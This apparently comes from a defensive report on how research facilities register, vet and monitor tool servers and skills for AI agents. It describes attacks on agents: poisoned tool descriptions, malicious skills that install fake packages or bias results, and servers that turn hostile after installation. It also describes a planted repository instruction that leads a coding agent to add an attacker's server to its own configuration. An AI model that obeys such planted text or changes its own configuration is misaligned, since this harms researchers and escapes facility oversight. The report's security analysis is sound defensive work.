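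The seriousness of a finding can also depend on where the server runs. The tool servers that Pan and colleagues tested ran on the user's own computer, where missing authentication is a minor fault. On a supercomputer's shared login machine, if a server listens on a network port, other users may be able to connect to it even though its author considered it private. The same code would then be a serious risk, because one researcher could use it to act on another's files.

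The survey figures apply most directly to the general-purpose tools that a research agent uses alongside its scientific ones, because such tools are common in the surveyed collections. An agent that analyses diffraction data may also need to read PDFs, search the web and edit spreadsheets, and a laboratory is more likely to download tools for these tasks than to write them. A poisoned description in one downloaded tool could also affect how the agent uses a carefully written scan tool. A facility that examines only its scientific software would miss the packages with the most evidence of risk.

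## How is a tool registered, and what should its record contain?

A facility can examine only the tools it knows about, so it needs a list of them. Adding a tool to such a list is usually called "registration", but people use the word for at least three different acts.

Suppose a beamline scientist has written a tool server for fine scans. She can list it in a public catalogue, where other laboratories can find it. Her facility can add it to the list of tools allowed on its instruments. A visiting researcher can add it to the settings of his harness, and his agent can then call it.

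| Act | Who decides | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing in a public catalogue | The publisher and the catalogue's operator | The tool exists and people can get it | Whether it is safe or correct |
| Admission to an institution's list | The institution | Somebody responsible has accepted the tool | Whether a particular agent should have it today |
| Addition to a user's configuration | The user, or a program acting for him | The agent can call the tool | Whether anyone has examined it |

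Adding a server, approving it and listing it in a catalogue are separate acts. A researcher can add a server that no catalogue lists, and a facility can approve one that it never publishes. A listing may also mean very little, since nine of eleven marketplaces accepted a security company's test entry.

Some services use "registration" to mean giving a piece of code an identifier, which doesn't imply that a person has approved the code. In the battery-solvent study by Pan and colleagues, for example, the agent wrote its own Python functions and registered them with Globus before running them on a supercomputer.

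### What a public listing verifies

The MCP project runs an official registry of public tool servers, which opened as a preview in September 2025. At that time, a publisher had to prove control of a GitHub account or web domain, and could then use only names that began with that account or domain. A server named `io.github.example-lab/scan` therefore came from someone with access to the `example-lab` account. The registry stored a description of each server and a pointer to its package, but not the code. It left security scanning to the sites hosting the packages and to other catalogues that reuse its entries.

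This check stops a stranger from publishing under a laboratory's name, but not from opening an account with a similar name, so it helps only users who know which name to expect. It also doesn't test the quality of the code.

Scientists need to know more than who published a tool. *Reining in an Agentic Harness for High Energy Physics* (Menzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes the official registry as a general discovery layer and proposes additional registries for high energy physics. Each entry would identify fixed versions of the tool's code, the interface the agent sees, and any outside software the tool runs, and would have an identifier that a paper can cite. Without the version information, two physicists could use a tool of the same name with different versions of a particle simulator and be unable to explain why their results differ.

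Few agent systems for particle physics are ready for such a registry. Of the 31 that Menzo and colleagues list, only five are known to offer their scientific operations through MCP. Two of those five come from their own group, so they are partly recommending the kind of software they already build. The argument for fixed versions doesn't depend on that, because physicists already expect to know which release of a program produced a published result.

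They think an agent should freely write code for a method that is still changing, and developers should turn the method into a registered tool once it is stable. This limits the work, since a record for a method that changes every week would soon be wrong.

### The hub planned at the Advanced Photon Source

The APS plans its own catalogue, the MCP/Skills Hub. It would connect any suitable harness with instrument controls, analysis software, facility documents and supercomputers. Du and colleagues call the hub the "most foundational missing piece" of their architecture.

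The design is deliberately simple. A GitHub organisation will hold the source code and documentation, with a separate repository for each tool or skill. A small website inside Argonne's network will let people search by name or purpose, such as "microprobe" or "ptychography", and link to the repositories. Each entry will point to a specific commit (a saved state of the code) or a release tag. Anyone updating an entry must log in through Argonne's single sign-on, and an administrator must then audit and approve the change.

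The hub would therefore combine two of the acts in the table above. Its listings would show who published a server, as those in the MCP Registry do, and also that an administrator had accepted a particular version.

It would be safer for every entry to store the release's commit identifier, even if people refer to the release by its tag. A person who controls a repository can usually move a tag to another commit. Git calculates a commit's identifier from its contents, so the identifier can't later refer to different code.

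The accelerator staff have already started a similar catalogue of skills, using procedures they first validated in operation. Du and colleagues want the two catalogues to refer to each other because some problems involve both the accelerator and a beamline. For example, if a beamline's measurements drift, the accelerator may be the cause. The beamline's agent could find a diagnostic skill for the accelerator and run it in read-only mode, without gaining permission to change the machine.

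A catalogue entry would not give an agent authority to act, so the services behind the tools would still have to identify the caller, the device and the permitted operation. Du and colleagues want a request to fail if the device's identity is unclear, so that the agent doesn't guess. They recommend connecting services in stages, starting with read-only information, then adding proposals for people to review, and only then execution of selected procedures.

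### What approval means if agents install tools

The hub would also have an interface that lets agents search for, download, install and start tools. A scientist with an unfamiliar analysis problem might get a suitable program within minutes. However, the administrator's approval of the catalogue entry could then be the only human decision before the tool runs.

That approval can't cover the circumstances of every later installation. An administrator could reasonably approve BAIT MCP's code once for all the beamlines it can serve. But whether an agent should be able to move motors at a particular beamline depends on facts outside the code, such as whether a fragile sample is in place at the time. BAIT MCP has no approval step of its own, so the decision also depends on which harness the agent installs it under.

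The agent would also choose tools by reading their descriptions, so a misleading description could lead it to install a tool as well as misuse one. The private website and the administrator's audit make this less likely than in a public marketplace. They don't prevent the agent from misunderstanding an accurate description and installing a tool for the wrong instrument.

The plan for the hub does not explicitly require a person to approve each installation. Du and colleagues do want human confirmation for operations that modify data on the host computer, and this rule could reasonably apply to new software too. Agents could still search freely and install approved tools that only read public data. For a tool that can write files or move hardware, somebody responsible for the instrument should confirm the installation. The request should show the tool's version, the instrument and the account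 the tool will use, because the administrator could not have known these details in advance.

### What GlueX would require of a workflow

Researchers often pass scripts to one another, and a script can become standard practice without anyone deciding that it should. Panta and colleagues argue that the existence of a script, or of a command that many people copy, gives it no scientific authority. For the GlueX experiment, they propose that an agent may run a workflow only after the institution has registered it with the following information:

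- **An owner with scientific authority over it.** This person can decide whether the method suits its purpose. The programmer who maintains the code may not be able to.
- **A versioned contract for inputs and outputs.** GlueX's event generators, which produce simulated particle collisions, accept free-form inputs. Requests for simulations also carry set-up commands in a free-text comment field. An agent that could fill in that field might be able to run commands that nobody had reviewed.
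- **An identified software and execution environment.** Panta and colleagues could not trace the running copy of the simulation system to a particular release of its source code.
- **Bounded parameters.** The agent can choose values only within limits that the institution has set.
- **A defined provenance record.** For much of GlueX's processed data, the names of folders are the main record of how the experiment produced it.

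A tool's record sometimes needs more than the program's version to make a result reproducible. GlueX jobs fetch calibration constants from a database when they run. The constants depend on the detector run, the chosen set of calibrations and the time, so the same program can give a different answer a month later from the same detector data. Their provenance record therefore has to include the state of the calibration database.

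An agent's request for a run would contain a closed list of input files and limits on computing resources. The agent could then follow the job and gather evidence for a scientist to check. Jefferson Lab has not deployed these controls, but it is connecting its existing workflow manager to its new data catalogue. Panta and colleagues consider this a natural basis for a registry. It would save staff from maintaining a separate list that could soon stop matching what the laboratory runs.

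### Declaring what a number means

An input schema can require a particle's mass to be a number without specifying whether that number is in GeV (the usual energy-based unit), which frame of reference it applies to, or which approximations went into it. One developer may consider these details obvious, while another makes different assumptions. An agent that combines their tools may never read the code that would show the difference.

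Menzo and colleagues propose adding a machine-readable "scientific contract" to each tool's record, listing the properties the tool requires of its inputs and those it guarantees for its outputs. Each declaration would be namespaced, meaning that it names the vocabulary that defines its terms. Without a namespace, two groups could both label their data "normalised" and mean different calculations. Each declaration would also be versioned, so that a later change to the vocabulary can't silently change the declaration's meaning.

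A compatibility resolver, which is conventional software, would compare these contracts. When a researcher assembles tools for a task, the resolver would check the conditions that apply to the whole set. Wherever one tool passes data to another, it would compare the sender's guarantees with the receiver's requirements and report the pair as compatible, incompatible, convertible through a registered adapter, or unresolved.

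In the earlier example, where the motor position is in micrometres and the tool expects millimetres, the resolver could insert a conversion or stop the call. The "unresolved" result matters because most existing tools have no contract, and if the software treated missing information as a match, a tool with an empty record would pass every check.

The harness could keep the full contracts out of the model's context and show the agent and the researcher only the mismatches, the available conversions and the unresolved assumptions.

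It is hard to get many groups to agree on the vocabulary and keep it up to date. Particle physicists have shared standard data formats for years, but they have found it hard to maintain richer metadata across different analysis systems. Menzo and colleagues say that no shared framework of this kind exists yet for agents in their field. A contract is also only the developer's claim, so somebody still has to test the tool. If a tool declares GeV but returns MeV, it would pass the resolver and its results would be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

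Registries could also hold named sets of tools and skills with fixed versions, called "loadouts". The agent would see only the tools in its loadout, and a paper could cite the loadout used to produce its results. Toolbase, an early program by two of the same physicists, can already search a collection of tools and save selected ones as a loadout.

### A record for a fine-scan tool

The record below applies these proposals to the fine-scan tool at the APS nanoprobe and adds limits of the kind Du and colleagues recommend. The tool is real, but the format and all the values are invented.

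```yaml
name: aps26id.acquire_fine_scan
version: 2.3.0
purpose: X-ray scan of a small area around a chosen point
owner: beamline scientist for 26-ID
maintainer: instrument software group
source:
  repository: aps-tools/26id-scan-server
  commit: 4b1d9c07e2a85f3366d0c9be71f2a4587de3190c
environment:
  software: container image 26id-scan, identified by its checksum
  location: 26-ID instrument server only
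inputs:
  x_center: {unit: micrometre, min: -5000, max: 5000}
  y_center: {unit: micrometre, min: -5000, max: 5000}
  width:    {unit: micrometre, min: 1, max: 50}
  step:     {unit: micrometre, min: 0.02, max: 1}
  dwell:    {unit: second, min: 0.001, max: 0.1}
combined_limits:
  total_scan_time: {unit: second, max: 1800}
outputs:
  image: {format: HDF5, dataset: /exchange/data}
conventions:
  aps.coordinates/1.2: sample_stage
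  aps.scan_position/1.0: centre
permissions:
  devices: scan stage, shutter and detector at 26-ID
  files: write to the current experiment's folder
  network: instrument network only
effects:
  moves_hardware: true
  exposes_sample: true
  reversible: false
confirmation: before every call
provenance: user, agent, tool version, arguments, approval, time, output file
review:
  reviewers: beamline scientist, controls engineer
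  date: 2026-09-14
  next_review: 2027-03-14
status: approved
```

Each field guards against a particular kind of failure.

| Field | What it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| `name`, `version` | A call to another instrument's scan tool, or a result that nobody can trace to a release |
| `purpose` | Use of the tool for a task that nobody has assessed |
| `owner` | A method that nobody has the authority to correct |
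| `maintainer` | A fault report that reaches nobody |
| `source` | Installation of code that differs from the code under review |
| `environment` | Changed behaviour after a library update, or installation on the wrong computer |
| `inputs` | Positions in the wrong unit or outside the permitted area |
| `combined_limits` | A scan with permitted settings that together take far too long |
| `outputs` | An analysis program that reads the wrong dataset |
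| `conventions` | A scan that treats the centre as a corner |
| `permissions` | Access to unrelated devices, files or computers |
| `effects` | A harness that treats a scan as a harmless lookup |
| `confirmation` | An exposure that nobody at the instrument agreed to |
| `provenance` | An image whose settings nobody can reconstruct |
| `review`, `status` | Reliance on an outdated or withdrawn approval |

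The combined limit is easy to overlook. A scan 50 micrometres wide and high, with steps of 0.02 micrometres, has about 6.25 million points. At 0.1 seconds per point, it would take just over a week. Each setting is within its own range, so only the limit on total time would stop the scan.

Because the record cannot enforce its own limits, the tool server has to reject values outside them, the account has to restrict access to files and devices, and the harness has to prompt for confirmation. If staff copy the limits into the record and the code by hand, the two will probably differ eventually. A facility could avoid this by generating the input schema and the server's checks from the record.

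The institution should also decide what goes in the `effects` field, because a publisher's label may be false. A reviewer who knows the instrument can correct it.

Skills need a different kind of record because they contain advice instead of inputs with limits. Du and colleagues want the record to name the scientist who supplied a procedure and the instrument it belongs to, and to include the supporting evidence, the conditions under which the procedure applies and its review status. The conditions matter because equipment changes. For example, published resolution figures for one GlueX detector date from before an upgrade. A skill with those figures could be well written, come from a real expert and still give bad advice.

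### Discovery without a fixed list

Some research systems let agents find tools that nobody has approved individually. *Mimosa Framework* (Legrand, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes Mimosa, an open-source system for scientific research that uses a language model to design a team of agents for each task. Before a task begins, Mimosa scans the local network over a set range of ports, which are numbered addresses where programs accept connections. It collects the tools of the MCP servers it finds, and the model divides these tools among the agents.

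This is convenient in a laboratory whose equipment often changes. Staff can start a new server through a companion program, Toolomics, without changing Mimosa itself. With the model DeepSeek-V3.2, Mimosa solved 43.1% of the 102 tasks in a benchmark of data-driven science. The benchmark measured success at scientific tasks, so it doesn't show how Mimosa would respond to a hostile server.

A response from a port shows only that a server is running, not who started it or whether anyone has reviewed it. A student's unfinished test server, or one that an intruder placed on the network, could join the available tools just as a validated server would.

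Legrand and colleagues rely on isolation to reduce this kind of risk. Toolomics runs its servers in containers with separate workspaces, which limits the damage a faulty server can do to other programs. However, a server started outside Toolomics would not be in one of those containers. Its descriptions could also mislead the model that assigns the tools, even if its code were isolated. A laboratory could keep most of the convenience of scanning by checking the results of each scan against an approved list. Agents could then use only the approved tools that the scan finds running.

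Rhea, one of the servers by Pan and colleagues, makes approval difficult in a different way, because its list of tools changes while the agent works. It gives agents access to the Galaxy ToolShed, a large collection of bioinformatics programs. Descriptions of every program would fill the model's context, so Rhea starts with a single tool, `find_tools`. The agent describes what it needs, and Rhea searches the ToolShed's documentation for the closest matches. It then generates an MCP tool for each match and notifies the harness, which refreshes its list.

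Pan and colleagues represent this in their notation by making the server's set of tools depend on the query:

```
C_k(q) = the tools that server k makes available after query q
```

A reviewer who inspected Rhea before its first use would find only `find_tools`. Approving the server therefore means approving the program that generates the tools and everything in the ToolShed that it can reach. This is still narrower than approving Mimosa's port scan, because all of Rhea's programs come from a known collection.

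Pan and colleagues tested the search with 380 questions that a language model wrote from Galaxy's training tutorials. Each question had one correct program, and the researchers measured how often it appeared among the top results. Searches based only on program names did worst, and results improved as the researchers added descriptions, longer documentation and README files. Questions from working scientists may be harder, since they are less likely to resemble the tutorials. The researchers also didn't examine the other programs returned with the correct one, although Rhea makes those available to the agent.

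Longer documentation improves the search, but if README files affect the results, a program's author can influence how often agents find the program. A facility could limit Rhea to fixed versions of selected programs and record every tool it generates. Researchers would lose immediate access to the rest of the ToolShed, but they could request additions.

### When an agent changes its own configuration

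All these lists are useful only if the harness enforces them. In many harnesses, adding a server takes a few lines in a text file, containing the server's name and either its address or the command that starts it. An agent with permission to edit files may be able to edit this one too.

An attacker could exploit this by planting a file with a hidden instruction in a code repository. A coding agent that read the file and followed the instruction could add the attacker's server to its own configuration. The harness might then connect to the server, or start it as a local program, the next time it loaded its settings. The attacker would need neither a catalogue entry nor the facility's approval.

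This could do more lasting damage than an ordinary prompt injection. Hidden text in a document affects the sessions where an agent reads it, but a server in the configuration can add its descriptions to every later session, even after the user has deleted the document.

A harness can reduce the risk by asking the user before it connects to a new server and showing the full address or start command. PegasusAI Studio, the workflow platform described earlier, already requires an agent to ask before it edits its own configuration. For instrument computers, a stronger solution is to keep the list of servers where only an administrator can change it. The operating system has to enforce this, because an agent with a command shell could otherwise change the file even if the harness's editing tool blocked the edit.

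The same protection should cover extensions to the harness. Du and colleagues discuss Pi, an open-source harness that developers can extend with packages from public repositories. These extensions run with the user's system permissions, so they can do as much damage as a local tool server. A facility that registered only its tool servers would have no record of these extensions.

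## How is a tool vetted before it is approved?

An approved list protects a laboratory only if someone has checked the tools on it. Vetting usually starts with automated checks that take seconds and ends with checks that need an expert. Each check finds a different kind of problem. The last one compares the tool's results with known answers, and it matters most in research because a tool with no security flaws can still return wrong scientific results.

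### The publisher and the dependencies

A reviewer first confirms who published the tool. A digital signature ties a package to the holder of a private key and shows whether anyone has altered the package since it was signed. It doesn't show that the holder is honest or careful. If an attacker steals the key, or the publisher signs a bad release, the signature is still valid.

Knowing a tool's publisher can be more useful after someone has found an attack. In *MalSkillBench*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 703 malicious skills to test scanners. Attackers had published these skills from 50 accounts on the marketplace ClawHub, and two of the accounts had published 569 of them. A facility that records the publisher of every tool can quickly suspend everything else from an account found to have published a malicious one.

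Next, a program lists the outside software packages that the tool uses and looks up each version in public databases of known flaws. This finds old flaws that already have a fix, but it can't find unreported ones and may miss a package named only in written instructions. In 607 of the 703 malicious skills, the instructions told the user or agent to install a fake prerequisite before starting the task. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) cites a subtler attack, in which a skill steers a coding agent towards recommending packages that the attacker has chosen. The reviewer therefore has to read a skill's instructions as well as its package list.

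*Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the US National Security Agency guidance that the Oak Ridge roadmap cites, also recommends choosing projects that are still maintained.

### The code and the description

Static analysis examines code without running it. CodeQL, one of the analysers that Kumar and colleagues used in their survey, turns a program into a database that a reviewer can query, for example to trace a value from a tool's argument to a function that runs shell commands.

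Scanning works much better for some flaws than for others. In *Same Name, Different Server*, a 2026 census of tool servers, raters checked 294 of a scanner's findings by hand and confirmed 56%. They confirmed 79% to 93% of findings for types of flaw that show in a single line, such as a dependency with no fixed version, but only 17% to 24% for types that depend on how the program later uses a value. The sample had 42 findings from each type of flaw, so 56% is not the share of real flaws among all the scanner's warnings.

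A scanner can reduce false alarms by running the program to test whether a suspected flaw is real. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) reports no false alarms for this method on a set of harmless servers. But the scanner missed kinds of flaw it had no model for, including those that let an input alter a database query, like the one Padilla found in a document-search server.

The reviewer also compares the tool's description with what the code does. A unit converter that opens a network connection needs an explanation, and the comparison could also expose a connector that secretly sends a copy of a user's results elsewhere. This check is hard to automate because the same action can be harmless or malicious. Many legitimate skills install a helper program or ask for a password. Guo and colleagues explain that the reviewer has to judge whether the advertised task justifies the action.

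Scanners that use a language model can make this judgement to some extent. They do worst on instructions that put biased or false content into an agent's answers. AI-Infra-Guard, from the technology company Tencent, caught 86.6% of all malicious skills in the benchmark but only 35.8% of this kind. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 92.7% of all malicious skills and 32.1% of this kind. This gap is serious for a laboratory, where a skill that quietly changes reported results may do more harm than one that steals a password.

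### A trial in isolation

In a trial, the reviewer runs the tool in a sandbox with invented data and fake credentials, and records the files it opens, the programs it starts and its network connections.

Truong-Le and colleagues built such a trial for skills. An agent in the sandbox reads the skill and tries its harmless parts. It skips any step that could steal credentials or run unknown code, and records what the skill wanted it to do. Software then scores each suspicious pattern at 40, 70 or 100 for severity, adjusts the scores for the quality of the evidence, and combines them:

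```
score = min(100, strongest pattern + 0.1 × sum of the others + bonus)
```

The bonus, at most 15, rewards independent pieces of evidence. One pattern at 70, two at 40 and a bonus of 5 give a score of 83. Because each weaker pattern adds only a tenth of its own score, a few common habits of honest programmers can't easily add up to a verdict of malice. The score is not a probability, and the researchers didn't test how much their results depend on the weights. A language model makes the final decision based on the trial, the static findings and the skill itself.

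With only the skill's content, the model reached an F1 of 0.70. (F1 combines the share of malicious skills caught with the share of flagged skills that are malicious, and a perfect score is 1.) Adding evidence from the trial raised it to 0.85, and adding static findings raised it to 0.89. The full system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught just as many but wrongly flagged 40 of the 60, though the choice of model may explain part of this difference. Because the test included only 60 harmless skills, the new system's true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 18%.

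Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a clean run doesn't prove a skill harmless. A tool may behave well until a certain date or until it finds a certain file. NSA describes a demonstration in which a malicious server showed a harmless instruction at installation and switched to a hostile one after its second use. An agent may also follow a hidden instruction only some of the time, so the instruction could do nothing during a trial run and take effect later. When Guo and colleagues generated skills with instructions concealed in comments or invisible characters, only 62.5% of the skills passed a check that the attack worked.

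Some scans need a sandbox too. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) points out that the scanner mcp-scan has to start a server to examine it, so hostile start-up code runs before the scan finishes.

An ordinary sandbox doesn't include the motors or X-ray beam that an instrument tool may control. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues recommend testing instrument tools on a digital twin, which simulates the physics of the equipment. A twin can reveal that a scan would hit the sample holder, but only if its model includes the holder.

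### The permissions

The code and the trial show what a tool normally does, while a permissions review covers what it could do if it had a flaw or if a hostile text misled the agent. The reviewer lists every file, service and device the tool can reach and removes those the task doesn't need. Li and colleagues found that skills don't have to include a binding statement of the access they need, so the reviewer may have to write this list from scratch.

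The reviewer needs to know which tools the agent will have at the same time, because permissions that are reasonable separately can be dangerous together. The NSA gives the example of a GitHub tool server with access to all of a user's repositories. A malicious or compromised tool could read a private repository and publish its contents in a public one. A research agent has the same problem if one tool reads unpublished data and another sends requests to any website.

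As with the narrow tokens for run 42, this check can't prevent misuse of a permission that the tool really needs.

### Scientific validation

None of the checks so far tests whether a result is correct. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an autonomous laboratory that reported discovering new materials and later had to publish a correction. The compounds it called novel were new to a prediction platform but not to science, and one had been in the training data. The corrected analysis also showed that automated measurements can lead to wrong conclusions that a human inspector would catch. A security review would not have caught these problems, because none of them involved an attack or a security flaw.

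The basic way to validate a tool is to run it on cases with known answers. For the fine-scan tool at the APS nanoprobe, a scientist could use a calibration sample that has a mark of known size at a known position, and centre the scan on the mark. If the mark appears in the corner of the image instead of the middle, the tool is treating the centre coordinates as a corner. If it appears a thousand times too large or too small, the units are wrong. For an analysis tool, she could use a dataset with accepted published values, or simulated data with a known answer. She should decide before the test how large a difference is acceptable, because it is easy to justify a disappointing result as close enough afterwards.

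The tests should also include data the tool can't handle, such as a measurement with too much noise or a material outside its range. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues describe an agent that fits crystal structures to X-ray diffraction patterns. Its scoring rewards credible fits and flags cases outside its scope, which removes the incentive to force a fit. A tool that returned a precise structure for pure noise would fail such a test, even if it got every ordinary case right.

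If a language model produces any part of the result, the test cases should be absent from its training data. Otherwise, the model might repeat a published answer without doing the analysis. This is another reason to follow Du and colleagues' advice that agents should run validated analysis software instead of doing the numerical work themselves.

The number of test cases limits what a reviewer can conclude. A tool that fails 14% of the time still has a 5% chance of passing 20 tests in a row. If a tool passes 60 tests without a failure, a reviewer can rule out a failure rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 tests. These figures assume that the test cases are independent and resemble real work, so 20 difficult and varied cases may reveal more than 300 easy ones.

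Validation takes expert time, and facilities don't yet have a finished common procedure to adopt. Ferreira da Silva and colleagues have made verification and validation across the whole research process a new milestone in their roadmap, with a first-year target.

### What a scanner's alarm is worth

Scanners are most attractive when there are too many tools for people to review. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 tools and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. If a scanner catches 90% of the malicious tools and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it raises 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. Only about 15% of its alarms are correct, and it misses 10 malicious tools.

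In general, if *r* is the share of tools that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the scanner catches and *a* the share of harmless tools it flags:

```
share of alarms that are right = r × d / (r × d + (1 − r) × a)
```

When *r* is small, harmless tools are so numerous that they cause most of the alarms, even if the false-alarm rate is low. The scan is still useful because only about 0.1% of the 9,415 tools without an alarm are malicious, compared with 1% of all tools before the scan.

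Guo and colleagues measured these rates for twelve scanner configurations, using 3,944 malicious and 4,000 harmless skills. They generated most of the malicious skills themselves and kept only those whose attack they could confirm in a test run. The table shows five of the configurations. Its last three columns show what the measured rates would give in the imaginary marketplace, with alarm counts rounded to the nearest ten.

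| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged | Alarms among 10,000 tools | Alarms that are right | Malicious tools missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 23.4% | 2,420 | 4% | 2 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 36.6% | 3,720 | 2% | 7 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 15.5% | 1,620 | 5% | 13 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 2.1% | 230 | 12% | 71 |
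| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 0.1% | 30 | 69% | 78 |

In the benchmark, where about half of the skills were malicious, 80.5% of Sentry's alarms were correct. That share would be much lower in a facility's own collection, because malicious skills would be rarer there. However, the benchmark's harmless skills were the most downloaded ones on ClawHub, which Guo and colleagues consider an especially demanding test, so false alarms might be rarer among ordinary skills.

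The rates also vary widely between benchmarks. In *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026), a local configuration of Cisco's scanner caught 6.5% of malicious skills and flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. *SkillSentry* (2026) reports that Cisco's scanner, used with a language model on another benchmark, caught 97% of malicious skills and flagged 54% of harmless ones. VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus programs, caught 87.9% of the 703 skills from real attacks, four times its rate on the full benchmark. Most of those skills delivered malware in the same way, which the service recognised.

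Developers' tests of their own tools deserve particular caution. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) reports an F1 above 0.98 for AI-Infra-Guard with the strongest models, on a benchmark released in the same paper. Guo and colleagues measured 0.86, but with a small model, which may explain much of the gap. SkillSentry, which runs each skill and watches the effects, caught 96% with few false alarms in its developers' tests. This agrees with Truong-Le and colleagues' finding that trials reduce false alarms, though an independent test would be more convincing.

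There is less evidence for tool servers. *When MCP Servers Attack* tested two scanners on 120 generated malicious servers, ten for each of twelve kinds of attack, and found that both had limited success.

A research facility can be small enough for somebody to read every tool and use the scanner as a second opinion. APEXA, the diffraction agent at the APS, has sixty tools. A scanner that flagged 5% of harmless tools would raise about three false alarms there. If a review took four hours per tool (an invented figure), one person could review all sixty in six working weeks, but would need more than a year for the marketplace's 585 alarms. Since the facility's own staff wrote many of the tools, reviewers should probably spend more time on limits and scientific validity than on signs of malice.

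### Who reviews, and by what rule

Du and colleagues want facilities to treat skills as code, with version numbers and a review workflow. They also want an additional level of review before deployment for any skill that drives motors or otherwise changes an instrument's state. This requirement depends on what the skill does, not on its length or whether it contains code, so even a page of plain instructions can need the additional review.

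An agent may suggest changes, such as an update to a skill after a session, but they should take effect only after the same testing, expert review and approval. Otherwise the agent could turn a workaround for one faulty motor into standard procedure.

Two reviewers besides the author would be a sensible minimum for a skill that moves hardware. A controls engineer can check the limits and the path to the instrument, and a beamline scientist can check the method. Either could easily miss a mistake in the other's field.

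Commercial directories have followed very different rules. OpenAI's former plugin store reviewed every plugin before publication, whereas Li and colleagues found no such requirement at the major skill marketplaces. Guo and colleagues say the 4,000 harmless skills in their benchmark had passed a security screening at ClawHub. Both accounts can be true if ClawHub screens skills after publication or introduced the screening recently.

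Even the plugin store's stricter rule would not be enough for a laboratory. Its reviewers could check the list of operations a plugin offered, but the code ran on the developer's servers, where the developer could change it later. A general store also can't judge whether a tool's results are accurate enough for a particular experiment. If a commercial directory publishes its rules, a listing there can save a facility some of the early checks, but it can't replace the permissions review or the scientific validation.

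### Government and standards guidance

The NSA guidance, from May 2026, is the most detailed official advice on MCP among the documents considered here. NSA advises organisations that already audit code to apply their strictest audit to MCP servers, especially new ones. It also recommends running servers locally where possible, enrolling them in an internal registry, and keeping an inventory of every deployed agent and tool, with versions, patches and known security concerns. Other recommendations cover sandboxes, logs and input validation.

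OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a list of risks from a software security non-profit, is still in beta. Vetting can find several of these risks before a tool is approved, such as passwords in the code, poisoned tools, tampered dependencies and inputs that run as commands. Others depend mainly on how an institution runs its tools, so a tool could pass every check and still expose the laboratory to them. These include missing logs, permissions that grow over time and information that leaks from one task to another.

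None of these three documents is binding on research institutions in general. NSA wrote its guidance as recommendations, as part of its work for national security systems, the Department of War and the defence industry, and says it may share the document more widely. OWASP's list and the Oak Ridge roadmap are also voluntary. Any of the three could become binding if a funder, a contract or the institution's own policy required it. A laboratory that does defence work should therefore check its contracts, while most university groups can treat the documents as advice. Existing rules about software, personal data and instrument safety still apply to a tool server.

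Both documents are about security, so an institution could follow all of their advice and never compare a tool's output with a known result.

### Slow review and unapproved tools

The main objection to vetting is that it delays research and may make security worse. If approval takes two weeks, a visiting scientist with only a few days of beam time has a strong reason to install the tool on her own computer and tell nobody. OWASP lists unapproved "shadow" servers among its ten risks and names research teams and data scientists among the people who set them up. Many of these servers have default passwords or loose permissions. A strict process could therefore leave a facility with more tools it doesn't know about than tools it has vetted.

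OWASP gives no figures for how common this is, but the concern is reasonable. The NSA recommends regular network scans for unauthorised servers. These help, but they would not find a local server that a harness starts without opening a network port.

A better reply is to match the review to what a tool can change. NSA recommends grouping tools by the sensitivity of their data, and the APS rule separates skills that change an instrument from those that don't. A facility could combine the two ideas in tiers like these, where each tier adds to the checks above it:

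| What the tool can do | Checks before approval | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Read public data | Publisher, dependencies, automated scan of code and description | Catalogue administrator |
| Read private data or contact outside services | Permissions review | Person responsible for the data |
| Write files, run code or submit jobs | Code review by a person, trial in isolation | Administrator of the system it acts on |
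| Move hardware or do anything irreversible | Trial on a simulator, then on a reference sample | Beamline scientist and controls engineer |

A literature search tool could then pass review within a day, leaving experts more time for tools that can do serious damage. The facility could also offer an isolated computer with public data, where researchers could try unreviewed tools immediately. This would suit many first experiments, but not work that needs the instrument or unpublished data.

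Under tiers of this kind, a read-only program that fits spectra would qualify for a light review because it can't damage a sample or delete a file, yet a mistake in it could affect every paper that uses its results. The facility should decide separately how much scientific validation a tool needs, based on how people will use its output. A program that only helps a scientist choose where to look next may need a few reference cases. A program whose numbers will go straight into publications or determine the next exposure needs a full set, including cases where the right answer is that the data show nothing.

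## What happens to an approved tool when it changes or fails?

A program that fits spectra can pass every reference case in March and give different answers in June, because an update has replaced one of the numerical libraries it uses. The catalogue still lists the program as approved, but the approval applies to software the facility no longer runs. NHIMG, a publication on machine and AI identities, advises institutions to treat an approval as invalid whenever a tool's schema, permitted actions, prompts, connectors or downstream permissions change. A research facility has to watch a few other things as well:

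| What changes | Example | How the facility could notice |
|---|---|---|
| The code | A new release converts units differently | Compare the installed version with the approved one |
| The description | A reworded sentence leads the model to use the tool for other tasks | Compare the description with a stored hash |
| A remote service | The operator replaces the neural network behind a segmentation tool | Rerun reference cases |
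| A dependency | A new library version rounds differently | Check every package against a list of approved versions |
| The model | A new model interprets the same description differently | Repeat a set of test tasks |
| The owner | The maintainer leaves, or a stranger takes over the account | Confirm the owner at fixed intervals |

A change of model is easy to overlook because the model isn't part of the tool. In the PLAXIS tests, success rates differed widely between models with the same server and skills. Du and colleagues suggest that a harness could switch to a local model during a session if the preferred one is unreachable, as long as the user can see the switch or has to approve it. Requiring approval is better if the agent can move hardware, because the backup model may be untested with those tools.

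### The phases of a tool server's life

*Model Context Protocol (MCP): Landscape, Security Threats, and Future Research Directions* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) divides the life of a tool server into three phases. In the creation phase, someone registers and installs the server and checks its code for tampering. In the operation phase, the server carries out calls. In the update phase, its maintainers check that permissions are still valid, keep versions consistent and remove outdated versions.

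After a tool is updated, withdrawn permissions may keep working, settings may drift away from a safe configuration, and users may reinstall a version with a known flaw. Users often do this for innocent reasons, such as when a researcher goes back to an old release because the new one broke her workflow. Unofficial installation programs may also install an outdated copy by default.

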